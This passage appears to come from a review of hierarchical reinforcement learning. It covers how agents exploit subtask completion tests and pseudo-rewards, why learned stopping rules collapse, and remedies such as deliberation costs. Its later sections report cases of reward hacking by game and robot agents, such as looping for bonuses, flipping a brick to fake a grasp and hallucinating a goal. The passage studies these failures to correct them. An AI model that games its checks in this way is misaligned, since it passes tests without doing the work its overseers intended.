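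This is strictly an early exit, since the agent earned the reward for going to the door without being able to leave. It got stuck because the reward at the door was easy to find and the longer sequence was not. The early-exit inequality, in which exiting early earns more than true completion, did not hold here, because an agent that followed every instruction would still have received the highest total reward. A designer could therefore check that full completion earns the most and still end up with an agent that never learns to do it.

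Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. In another test, they removed the reward from a percentage of the subgoals or added a small one-time reward at the same percentage of locations on the map. The added rewards hurt learning more, but there are far more locations than subgoals, so 10% of the map contains many more mistakes than 10% of the subgoals. Their theoretical argument compares upper bounds on the loss, and a higher bound doesn't prove that the actual loss is higher. They acknowledge that their tasks, where rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

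False negatives can be just as serious if the detector also controls when the agent moves on to the next subtask. For example, in the DoorKey runs of Hounwanou and colleagues, the agent never got past its first subtask.

Huang and colleagues also trained agents with real detectors based on vision-language models, which compare images with text. These detectors gave high scores to recordings of an action played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added, and to recordings that showed only half of a two-part instruction. In the original designs, the agent could keep earning reward for an instruction until it had collected 2 points, and the program then moved on to the next one. An agent that scored 0.5 at each step could therefore be credited with completing an instruction after four steps without carrying it out.

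High accuracy on test data did not prevent the problem. In Crafter, 98% of the behaviour that one detector accepted in the test data was correct, but the agent trained with it scored 9.4, while an agent without a detector scored 16.8. Huang and colleagues found the instructions too rigid to allow for events such as a zombie attack, which may explain part of the gap.

The proposed remedy, BiMI, gives the reward only once and raises the score needed for acceptance. It sets the threshold so that the detector still accepts about 90% of genuine completions in a separate set of examples. It also reduces the reward by the share of steps on which the detector accepted the instruction during the previous round of training. If the detector accepted "climb the ladder" on 30% of steps, for instance, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7.

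The table shows results for one of the two detectors tested. The scores are based on success rates for individual subtasks and use a different scale in each game. Minigrid is a grid world where the agent has to touch objects in a given order.

| Training reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
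| Original detector | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Threshold and one-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Full BiMI with exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI clearly helped in Minigrid, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it worked best together with the exploration bonus. In Crafter, every version with the detector did worse than having no detector. Subtracting the frequency made the results there worse because it reduced the reward for eating and drinking, which the agent has to do repeatedly to survive. The experiment introduced the threshold and the one-time reward together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

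A learned test can also accept an outcome the agent didn't cause. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) describes an agent that notices unfamiliar situations, identifies which features made them unfamiliar and learns a classifier for those features as a new subgoal. The agent explored more efficiently than both an agent without a hierarchy and one whose subgoals were complete states. But some classifiers responded to things the agent couldn't control, such as moving enemies. A policy could satisfy such a classifier by waiting for an enemy to move into the right place. The paper suggests filtering out these subgoals by estimating what the agent can control, but leaves this to future work.

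### Stopping early on purpose

Stopping before reaching a subgoal is sometimes the right decision. In *Hierarchical and Partially Observable Goal-driven Policy Learning with Goals Relational Graph*, Ye and Yang (2021) had an agent search for a particular goal on a 16-by-16 grid with obstacles. The agent could see only the 7-by-7 area around it. The high-level policy chose one of the visible goals as a subgoal, and the low-level policy had up to ten steps to reach it. On the way, a goal closer to the final destination might come into view, making the rest of the trip unnecessary.

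The system learns which goals tend to be near one another. For each pair of goals, it estimates how likely and how soon the second will appear while the agent is heading for the first. Each trip scores γᵏ⁻¹ if the second goal appears at step k, and 0 if it doesn't appear. The average score, adjusted for a prior guess, becomes the strength of the link between the two goals. The system uses these links to plan a route from the current subgoal to the final goal. As soon as any later goal on that route comes into view, it stops the low-level policy and returns control to the parent.

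Ye and Yang tested the system with and without the early-stopping rule on 20 new maps, using five random seeds and 100 tasks for each group of goals. Without the rule, the overall success rate fell from 74% to 64%. The drop was small for goals that the agent had pursued in training (57% to 55%) and larger for new ones (70% to 58%).

The low-level policy can't exploit this rule, because it still earns its reward only by reaching the subgoal, and the program interrupts it based on progress towards the final goal.

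Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, let the parent interrupt subgoals. At every step, the parent proposes a new subgoal and compares it with the current one. In one version, it switches if the new subgoal's estimated value exceeds the current one's by more than a set margin. This is useful when circumstances change, as when a ship is waiting for a drawbridge that opens at an unpredictable time. The method succeeded more often than the same kind of agent without interruptions in four of seven environments, with the clearest gains in the two with random events.

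Bortkiewicz and colleagues warn that a parent that controls the length of subtasks may misuse that control if the program discounts rewards once per subtask instead of once per step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.97 and a disaster lies 100 steps ahead. With ten-step subtasks, the disaster counts at 0.97¹⁰, or about 74% of its full weight. With one-step subtasks, it counts at 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The parent could therefore make the disaster seem less important by ending every subtask quickly, without doing anything to avoid it. Discounting by elapsed time, as in Sutton, Precup and Singh's options, removes this incentive. In the experiments, changing the discounting alone had no consistent effect on performance, so the warning is based on the calculation and not on observed behaviour.

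## Experiments in which the agent learns when to stop

In the experiments above, people decided when each subtask should end. An agent can also learn when to stop from the task's own reward. Its options then tend to shrink until each lasts a single step, and the parent makes a new choice at every step. The agent gets no extra reward for stopping, so this differs from repeated exit, though the two look similar. Researchers have tried to prevent this shortening by penalizing each stop, but the penalty does little to keep an agent from collecting a pseudo-reward over and over.

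### The stopping update

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method for learning when to stop. Option-critic trains the low-level policies, their stopping rules and the parent's choices together. The designer chooses the number of options but adds no subgoals or extra rewards, so the policies have no completion test to exploit.

Suppose option o is running when the agent arrives in state s, and that it stops there with probability β. Let Q(s, o) be the estimated value of continuing the option and V(s) the value of letting the parent choose again. The value of arriving in s is then

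(1 − β) Q(s, o) + β V(s) = Q(s, o) − β A(s, o)

where A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s) is the advantage of continuing. The agent adjusts the stopping rule to increase this value, so β moves in the direction of

−A(s, o)

The update makes stopping more likely where the current option is worth less than choosing again, and less likely where it is worth more. It is still in use. For example, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on it for neural networks made up of specialised sub-networks.

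### Why options shrink to one step

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) analysed a version in which V(s) is the value of the best option in state s. The current option can't be worth more than the best one, so A is never positive and the update can only raise β.

For example, suppose two options are equally good but their estimated values fluctuate between 4.9 and 5.1. When the current option's estimate is 0.2 lower than the other's, the update makes stopping more likely. When its estimate is higher, A is 0 and β doesn't change. β therefore keeps rising over many fluctuations. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) also names noise in the value estimates as a possible cause of the collapse.

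If V(s) also accounts for the parent's occasional random choices, it is slightly lower, which gives the best option a small positive advantage. In practice, this advantage has not been enough to prevent early stopping. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained option-critic agents on Atari video games with a parent that chose at random 10% of the time. Without a remedy, the average probability of stopping rose quickly to 100%.

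Stopping an option too often doesn't lower the return, because the higher-level policy can pick the same option again without a penalty. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that options trained only for return tend to disappear eventually, since basic actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally.

Unlike the endless pickups in the taxi variant, this collapse earns no pseudo-reward. The agent may still finish the task as fast as before, but its options are no different from basic actions. A designer can tell the two problems apart by checking the task's own reward, which falls when an agent loops for a bonus but may not fall when its options collapse.

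Klissarov and colleagues note that the opposite failure sometimes occurs, where a single option runs for the whole of every episode and leaves the parent policy nothing to decide.

### Making it harder to stop

Bacon and colleagues' remedy was to add a constant η to the advantage. The stopping probability then moves in the direction of

−(A(s, o) + η)

The constant acts as a margin. With η = 0.2, the agent becomes more likely to stop only if choosing again is worth at least 0.2 more than continuing. When the current option is already the best one, A is 0 and the margin makes the agent less likely to stop, so β no longer drifts in only one direction. But the agent may stay with an option that is up to 0.2 worse than another.

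Harb and colleagues gave a reason for the margin. They assumed that choosing an option takes computation, while following one costs little, so a good set of options should let the agent decide less often. They therefore subtracted a deliberation cost of η from the reward each time an option stops. If the option continues with probability κ at every step, its average cost per step is

(1 − γκ) η

With γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs a penalty of η per step. The penalty falls to about 0.11η per step if the option continues 90% of the time, and to about 0.02η if it continues 99% of the time.

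The cost can enter the calculation in two ways. If the agent considers only the next charge, its value estimates contain only the task's reward, and the result is the same margin that Bacon and colleagues used. If it also counts later charges, they lower its value estimates like any other negative reward. Harb and colleagues tried both on four Atari games, with charges from 0.005 to 0.03. These are some of the final scores:

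| Charges counted | η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Next only | 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| All | 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| All | 0.01 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| All | 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, options trained with a penalty lasted much longer and tended to stop at intersections, where the agent has to choose a direction. Higher penalties also reduced the probability of stopping, as intended. The scores are weaker evidence because they change erratically with small changes in the penalty, η, and Harb and colleagues report one number for each setting without a measure of spread.

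The right penalty also depends on the game. A penalty of 0.02 matters if two options differ in value by 0.01, but not if they differ by 100. Harb and colleagues found that the same penalty had less effect in games with higher returns. Harutyunyan and colleagues later criticised the method for being very sensitive to this setting.

Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, varied the margin from 0 to 0.10 for a simulated robot in a maze of four rooms. They trained five agents at each setting and stopped training after about 500,000 steps if an agent had not converged:

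| Margin | Steps to converge | Average option length | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91,826 | 1.0 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 112,610 | 5.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.02 | 145,782 | 5.2 | 30.6 |
| 0.05 | 239,665 | 8.7 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 500,579 | 45.3 | 50.4 |
| 0.10 | 500,336 | 33.4 | 41.8 |

Agents without a margin learned fastest, but their options lasted only one step. Small margins made options longer without making the final path much longer. With a margin of 0.08, the average option covered most of the route, and the agents had not converged when training ended. A designer who wants lasting options therefore has to avoid both kinds of collapse, and the range of usable margins in this maze was narrow.

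In another experiment, Johnson and Weitzenfeld compared learned stopping rules with agents that had to stop at every step. Learned stopping took 118,490 steps to converge and forced stopping took 172,864, with almost equal path lengths. The difference in convergence was statistically significant, but it is hard to attribute to longer options, because the agents with a margin of 0 also stopped at nearly every step and converged faster than either group. Results for the standard margin of 0.01 also varied a lot between experiments in the same maze, from 112,610 to 175,056 steps.

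Johnson and Weitzenfeld also replaced the learned stopping rules with hand-written ones that ended an option at each doorway and at the goal. These agents took about twice as long to converge as agents with learned rules, and their paths were 11 steps longer. Johnson and Weitzenfeld think the fixed rules reduced exploration because the agents could no longer try different options in the middle of a room. Even exit conditions based on sensible subgoals, such as doorways, can therefore slow learning if they limit what the agent tries.

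### Training options to end predictably

Harutyunyan and colleagues took the task's reward out of the stopping rule altogether. In their method, the Termination Critic, the low-level policies still learn from the task's reward, but each stopping rule learns to make the option's final state predictable. It minimises the entropy of the final states,

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, an option that ends in each of four states a quarter of the time has an entropy of 2 bits. If it ends in one state 90% of the time and in another 10% of the time, its entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if it always ends in the same state, its entropy is 0.

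The probabilities cover all the states where the option may start. Otherwise, an option could end in a different state for each starting state and still score perfectly.

To train the stopping rule, the agent learns a model of where each option is likely to end from any given state. It then compares the current state with the states where the option would probably stop if it continued. If the option already ends in the current state more often than in those other states, the update tends to make stopping there more likely. Small differences in how often the option ends in each state therefore grow, until most stops happen in a few frequently visited states. A second term in the update corrects for states where the option often ends in general but is unlikely to end from the particular starting point.

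Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the Termination Critic in a four-room maze, where the goal moved to another of eight possible locations every 20 episodes. It learned better than option-critic with a deliberation cost, and its options usually stopped in small, distinct areas. The other method's stopping probabilities tended to settle at 0 or 1 throughout the maze.

In a separate test, they built sets of options that differed in how predictable their endings were and gave them to a planning program. Sets with more predictable endings generally made planning faster. This supports the idea that options should have predictable results. However, the program planned for many goals, so the benefit may be smaller for an agent with only one.

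The entropy does not depend on which state the option ends in. If Navigate(Blue) always took the taxi to Red, its entropy would be 0, the best possible score. Unlike T-STAR, the Termination Critic does not favor end states that suit the next skill. An option's usefulness depends instead on the policies and the parent, which still learn from the task's reward.

An option that never stops is another possible problem, because it has no final state. Harutyunyan and colleagues had to assume that every option eventually stops. Their algorithm did not collapse into endless options in the experiments, but they had no general way to guarantee that it never would.

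None of these remedies had solved the problem by 2025. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a designer who uses a deliberation cost must still choose its value for each environment, and they describe a more general solution as an open area of research.

### A charge based on the next-best option

One recent proposal lets the agent set the charge itself. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, make the charge for stopping option o in state s approximate

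max{0, Q(s, o) − value of the best other option in s}

If the current option is worth 5.0 and the best alternative is worth 4.2, the target penalty for stopping is 0.8. If the alternative is worth 5.1, the penalty is zero. The penalty scales with the values, so the designer doesn't have to choose a number for each task.

The agent can't learn this charge by maximising its return. If J⁰ is the return from the task's reward alone, the return with charges is

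J = J⁰ − expected discounted charges

With the policies and stopping rules held fixed, the charge affects only the second term. Lowering the charge never decreases J, so training pushes the charge to zero. Ammoura and colleagues instead train the charge to match the gap between the options' values, without letting this training change those values.

The experiment compared the method with four others in a four-room maze, using ten training runs per method. The duration-based charge in the table is an earlier design that decreases the longer an option lasts.

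| Method | Steps to goal | Average option length |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed charge of 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed charge of 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Duration-based charge | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Value-gap charge | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The duration-based penalty produced by far the longest options and the longest routes, so making options last longer is not enough to make them useful. The agents with the shortest routes used options that lasted three steps on average. Both fixed penalties led to longer routes than no penalty, though results varied a lot between runs.

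The second test was Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. After 250 episodes, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the value-gap charge succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed charge and 15% for the duration-based charge. Over all 250 episodes after the move, the success rates were 97%, 88% and 89%, respectively.

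The averages over the first ten episodes come from only ten runs per method, and the runs differed widely. For the fixed charge, the reported mean of 18.0% and standard deviation of 38.2 points are possible only if one run succeeded in all ten episodes, another in eight, and the other eight runs in none. The value-gap method's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Ammoura and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to a drop in the penalty for switching options. When the goal moves, the old option loses value, which reduces the penalty for leaving it. But the other agents' fixed penalty in Pinball was only 0.02, while reaching the goal gave a reward of 10,000. Unless the rewards were rescaled, such a small penalty is very unlikely to have kept those agents from switching. They did not test plain option-critic in Pinball, so the experiment does not show whether agents recover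 just as quickly with no penalty.

The method also depends on accurate value estimates. If the agent ranks its options wrongly, it penalizes the wrong stops. After the task changes, the learned penalty may stay out of date for a while. Ammoura and colleagues have not proved that the values and penalties converge when the agent learns both at once.

### Whether learned stopping helps

Liu and Jing question whether an agent gains anything by learning a stopping rule that maximises return. Training pushes the rule towards continuing the current option only if it is worth more than choosing again. They prove that such a rule either is redundant or can block exploration.

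The stopping rule is redundant if it uses the same value estimates as the parent and the parent always takes the best option. No option can then be worth more than choosing again, so the rule ends the current option at every step.

The test can block exploration when the parent chooses an option that looks worse. In Liu and Jing's example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 0.5. Each option contains two actions, and the agent tries each action once. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option give 0, so the agent estimates that option's value at 0.

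A parent that gives a bonus to rarely tried options would eventually choose the good option again if the bad one stopped. But the stopping rule leaves out the bonus and compares 0.5 with 0, so the agent continues with the bad option. It never collects the data that would correct its estimate, and it loses an average of 0.25 at every step. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, the loss after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64. An agent that always stops loses at most 64 ln T + 2.2. After a million steps, the loss is at least about 15,625 with the learned rule and at most about 886 with always stopping.

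This is a worst case. Liu and Jing also give an example in which the agent starts with the better option, and the same rule keeps it from wasting time on the worse one. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that interrupting an option whenever another choice is worth more improves performance. Liu and Jing's result doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem assumes exact values for a fixed parent policy. A learning agent has only estimates, and its choices determine which estimates improve.

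Liu and Jing then tested option-critic in FourRooms, the maze that Bacon and colleagues had used. They compared learned stopping with stopping at every step under five kinds of movement, from fully reliable to random jumps, with 350 training runs per setting. The measure was the average number of steps to the goal in the last 100 training episodes:

| Number of options | Effect of learned stopping |
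|---|---|
| 2 | 12% to 24% fewer steps |
| 4 | Between 1% fewer and 5% more |
| 8 | 11% to 37% more steps |

This pattern fits the theory, since a parent with more options has more to explore. With neural networks, the differences did not consistently favor one method, and most were too uncertain to tell which method was better.

Scores during training also include the effect of random exploratory choices, so Liu and Jing stopped training and calculated exactly how long each agent would take to reach the goal in a version of the maze where each step has a reward of −1. Learned and forced stopping showed no clear difference for any number of options. With one option, both needed about 960 steps on average, and with eight, they needed 117 and 122. Adding options greatly reduced the number of steps, even when every option lasted a single step.

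Extra options helped mainly by compensating for poor exploration within each option. Low-level policies often settled on the first action that seemed good and never tried another. In one setting, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states. Adding options didn't improve this, but the share of states where every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. In the original version of the maze, which rewards only the goal, having agents take some random actions in the second half of training cut the average trip with a single option from 307 steps to 55.

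Better results with more options therefore don't show that the options need to last. But Liu and Jing's experiments measured only how quickly an agent reached one goal, so they didn't test most of the arguments for lasting options. Klissarov and colleagues argue that an agent that commits to a course of action can explore farther from its starting point, and that information about a distant reward passes back through fewer decisions. A planning program can also look further ahead with fewer predictions, so fewer errors build up. People can follow a plan made of steps such as "reach the stairs" more easily than a list of motor commands. The agent may also be able to reuse an option in another task.

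The return on a single task captures these benefits only if they help the agent on that task during training. An agent that maximises this return has no reason to preserve an option for later use, so one-step options are consistent with its objective even though they fail a designer who wanted reusable skills. Liu and Jing's proof covers only stopping rules trained on return. They describe deliberation costs as stopgaps because the underlying incentive to stop remains, but they leave open whether a different objective, such as one based on a penalty or on predictability, can be shown to help.

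### What a charge per stop does to repeated rewards

A penalty for stopping can also discourage an agent from completing a subtask over and over for its pseudo-reward, but only by reducing the net reward for each completion. If a subtask has a pseudo-reward of b and a stopping penalty of c, each completion earns b − c, whether or not it helps with the larger task.

In the taxi variant with endless pickups, suppose the agent pays a charge each time Get stops:

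| Charge | One round of Pickup and Putdown | Direct delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | −2 | 11 |

With a charge of 5, each round still earns 3 points, so an agent with 200 steps can collect 300 points from 100 rounds, compared with 16 for delivering the passenger. Rounds stop earning points at a charge of 8, which is the pseudo-reward of 10 minus the 2 points each round loses in step penalties. Without step penalties, the charge would have to equal the full pseudo-reward to remove the gain. At a charge of 10, a pickup that leads to a delivery also earns no net bonus, so the delivery is worth the same 11 points as in the original task.

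With discounting, a smaller penalty may be enough. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, a subtask took 4 steps and had a pseudo-reward of 1, and finishing the task gave a reward of 20. A penalty of about 0.23 would make finishing better than repeating the subtask forever, but the designer could get the same result by lowering the pseudo-reward to 0.77. The right penalty or pseudo-reward depends on the final reward and the length of the cycle.

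The margin that Bacon and colleagues used would not help in the taxi variant, because it changes only how the agent learns its stopping rule, and the exit condition for Get is fixed. The value estimates still contain the full pickup bonus, so the parent's incentive to repeat the round is unchanged.

A fixed charge doesn't correct an early exit either. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.95, a hollow exit was 2 steps away and true completion 10 steps away, both with a pseudo-reward of 1. With a charge of 0.5, the hollow exit has a value of 0.45 and true completion 0.30, so the policy still leaves early. If the charge exceeds the pseudo-reward, both exits have a negative value and the policy does best by never stopping. The parent may have to call the subtask again after a hollow exit and incur a second charge, which can teach the parent to avoid that subtask. But the low-level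 policy doesn't learn from the second charge if its own reward ends at the exit.

A switching penalty based on the gap between option values has a different weakness, because it depends on the same values that the pseudo-reward distorts. If those values include the pickup bonus, another round of the loop has a higher estimated value than delivering the passenger. Each switch that continues the loop then leads to the higher-valued option, so its penalty is zero.

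## Reported cases from robots and games

Researchers have also come across early and repeated exits while training agents for other purposes. Most of these agents used a single policy to choose every action rather than a hierarchy, and their subtasks existed only as extra terms in the reward. But a low-level policy could find and exploit a badly defined subtask reward in the same way.

### Riding in circles

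Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal, rewarding it for progress towards the goal. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect this reward forever. Riding away from the goal did not cancel the reward for riding towards it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the design as a hierarchy of reward signals, intended to keep the extra reward separate from the base task. But such a hierarchy doesn't need a parent policy that calls subtasks, so the bicycle case is weak evidence about agents that have one.

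Ng, Harada and Russell report a similar case from soccer, in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball stayed beside it and touched it repeatedly. They trace such bugs to bonuses that are not potential-based.

Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in one corner, the goal was in the opposite corner, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses on a direct route are worth about 32 points. Stepping right and left forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50 points, so the loop is better unless reaching the goal is worth more than about 26.

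In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. This decline is a warning sign, because if the task were merely difficult, the agent would normally improve or stay at the same level.

A similar bonus did less harm in their second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent earned the bonus for moving the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. The aim was to keep the episode going as long as possible, so collecting the bonus repeatedly also helped with the task. However, the agent would have earned no bonus for keeping the pole perfectly upright, so the bonus still changed which policy was best.

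### Targets and shields that come back

Some rewards are repeatable because the environment restores what the agent has used up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, including a well-known one about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In that case, researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets, which reappear after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

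Another reported case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each unit of an army has its own learned policy. Its designers rewarded damage to the health or shields of enemy units. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate, so instead of killing Protoss units, the agents let them recover and then damaged them again. The designers later patched the exploit.

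In an experiment on the same benchmark without intermediate rewards, the agents' rewards rose as the researchers had hoped. But when the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the agents were leaving the area where the learned policies had control. The game then handed the units to its built-in program, which fought well. This resembles a low-level policy that exits early and gets credit for what another controller does next. The researchers changed the boundary rule so that the built-in program no longer took over.

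Repetition was also common in a 2021 competition for agents that play NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game's score, which increases with each monster killed. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

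### Flipping the brick

The best-known early exit comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. An agent rewarded only for the finished stack learned nothing, so they added rewards for parts of the task. In the final design, at each of an episode's 150 steps, the agent received 0.125 if its fingers were at the brick, 0.25 if it had grasped the brick and 1 if it had stacked it.

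The program counted the brick as grasped when a point on it was at least 3 cm above the table. If the point was chosen correctly, it could be that high only when the arm was holding the brick. In one version the program measured the wrong point, and the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Popov and colleagues list this among the unexpected failures they met while designing the reward and show examples in a video, but they don't describe how they corrected it.

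Krakovna, in *Specification gaming*, identifies the point as the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. The post says the reward depended on the height of this face, but a reply in the discussion below it clarifies that the agent received a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 cm up. Flipping the brick was therefore enough. If the reward had kept increasing with height, the agent would have had a reason to lift the brick after flipping it, or to place it upside down on the other brick.

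Popov and colleagues also describe an agent that grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, much like the furniture-assembly skills that left the next skill with a bad starting position. In another failure they describe, the agent kept holding the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Holding the brick was probably not the best policy. Under the final reward values, four steps without reward would lose 1 point compared with holding on, and the finished stack would earn that point back within two steps. The agent more likely got stuck because it had to give up a reward it had already learned to get before it could discover a larger one. In the bicycle and CoastRunners cases, by contrast, repetition could earn more than finishing.

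Popov and colleagues got their agent past the grasping stage by adding a reward that increased as the arm moved the held brick closer to the stacking position. They also trained agents with a reward only for the finished stack, starting episodes at random points along successful attempts by an earlier controller so that the agent was often close to finishing. All of these agents learned the task within a million steps. This method removes the grasping reward and any exploit of it, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

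A person judging success can also mistake a false grasp for a real one. In a case that Dharna and colleagues retell, people compared short video clips of a robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

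### Items that nobody crafted

Minecraft players need wood to make a crafting table, a table to make a wooden pickaxe, and that pickaxe to mine stone for a better one. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate videos of human players, then trained it further using reinforcement learning, with a reward for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

Dharna and colleagues describe how this agent got rewards for items it had not made. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory even though the player has not crafted it. The player can't use it, but the reward program counted it as obtained. The agent collected rewards for such items and then had no real crafting table to make a pickaxe with.

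The OpenAI researchers suspected that this was the main reason the agent failed to learn even the early steps. The exploit did not appear when they started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human games, in which players reliably make real tables and tools. They attribute this to the model already being good at the basic steps. An agent that often reaches later items loses more reward than it gains by faking an early one.

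The original report, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), also describes a problem that occurs when the completion test is correct. After making the wooden pickaxe, the agent can get cobblestone fastest by leaving the crafting table behind and digging straight down. But it needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe, so it would do better to take the table along. As in the two-door maze, the quickest way to complete one subtask leaves the agent badly placed for the next.

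### An oracle on the first floor

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack. A language model compared pairs of the game's text messages and chose the one that suggested better play, and a second program learned from these choices to give each message a reward. In one task, the agent also received 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. With both rewards, it succeeded in about 30% of episodes, while agents trained without the message rewards made no meaningful progress.

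Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never went below the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and stayed near another monster without attacking it. A hallucinating player sees monsters keep changing appearance. If the agent survived until the monster looked like the Oracle, the program marked the task complete, because the program checked only how the neighbouring character appeared.

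This early exit took a long time, so a short route can't explain why the policy learned it. The rewarded state was probably easier to find by trial and error than the real goal, as with the agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* that kept going to the door without a key.

Klissarov and colleagues then changed the completion test so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still made progress, but succeeded less often. In a separate experiment, they kept the faulty test and reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their general meaning. The resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Small changes to another part of the reward can therefore determine whether an agent finds a flaw in the completion test.

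The agent trained only on the game's reward did not find the exploit, although the same flaw was there. Dharna and colleagues add that earlier algorithms tested on this task had not found it either. A completion test that seems reliable with one agent may therefore fail with another that explores better.

### Paying once or every time

Designers of game benchmarks have to decide whether completing a subtask a second time earns a reward. In MineRL, a set of Minecraft tasks built for a research competition, the main task is to obtain a diamond, and agents are rewarded only for the first item of each kind. According to the organisers' *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each item is worth twice as much as the one before it, except the diamond, which is worth four times as much.

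Like the taxi with two passengers to collect, a MineRL agent has to repeat some subtasks because it needs several pieces of some materials, but the reward doesn't indicate that a second piece is useful. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes a hierarchical agent for the competition, makes this point about the base materials for tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) keeps the rule of one reward per item per episode and notes that the agent must learn to collect some items several times to reach the next milestone.

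The problem is worse if each item has its own low-level policy, trained only on that item's reward. A policy for collecting wood would earn nothing after the first piece, even when the parent needs more. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) instead rewards every needed item until the agent has the required amount, which gives the agent a reason to collect enough but not more. The designer has to know how much of each item the later steps require, which is easy with Minecraft's fixed recipes but may not be elsewhere.

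Rewarding every item makes sense when quantity is the goal. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) describes a wood-collecting task that gives 1 point for each unit and ends at 64 units or at the step limit. Its navigation task gives 100 points for reaching the target. An optional version adds a reward at every step for the change in distance to the target, so an agent that walks away loses the reward it gained by getting closer.

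In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues gradually reduced the reward for a repeated message by dividing it by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the original reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so even endless repetition earns only about 1.2 times the first reward in total. When they removed the division, the agent got into endless loops. The language model's preferences encouraged the agent to use objects such as armour and weapons, but it had no actions for doing so.

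A badly placed exit condition can also deny the reward to an agent that has completed the task. When a player breaks diamond ore in Minecraft, the diamond sometimes goes straight into the inventory and sometimes falls to the ground. MineRL's original diamond environment ended the episode as soon as the ore broke. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that many successful episodes ended before the agent could pick up the diamond and receive its reward. The researchers discovered this by having people play the game, and they built a corrected version.

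### Frequency and the effect of hierarchy

These reports show that agents exploit subtask rewards even when no one intends them to. The evidence about the cause is strongest where researchers changed one thing and the behaviour changed with it, as when Klissarov and colleagues excluded hallucinations from the completion test. The report on the flipped brick is weaker evidence about the cause, because Popov and colleagues give only a one-line explanation of the faulty reward.

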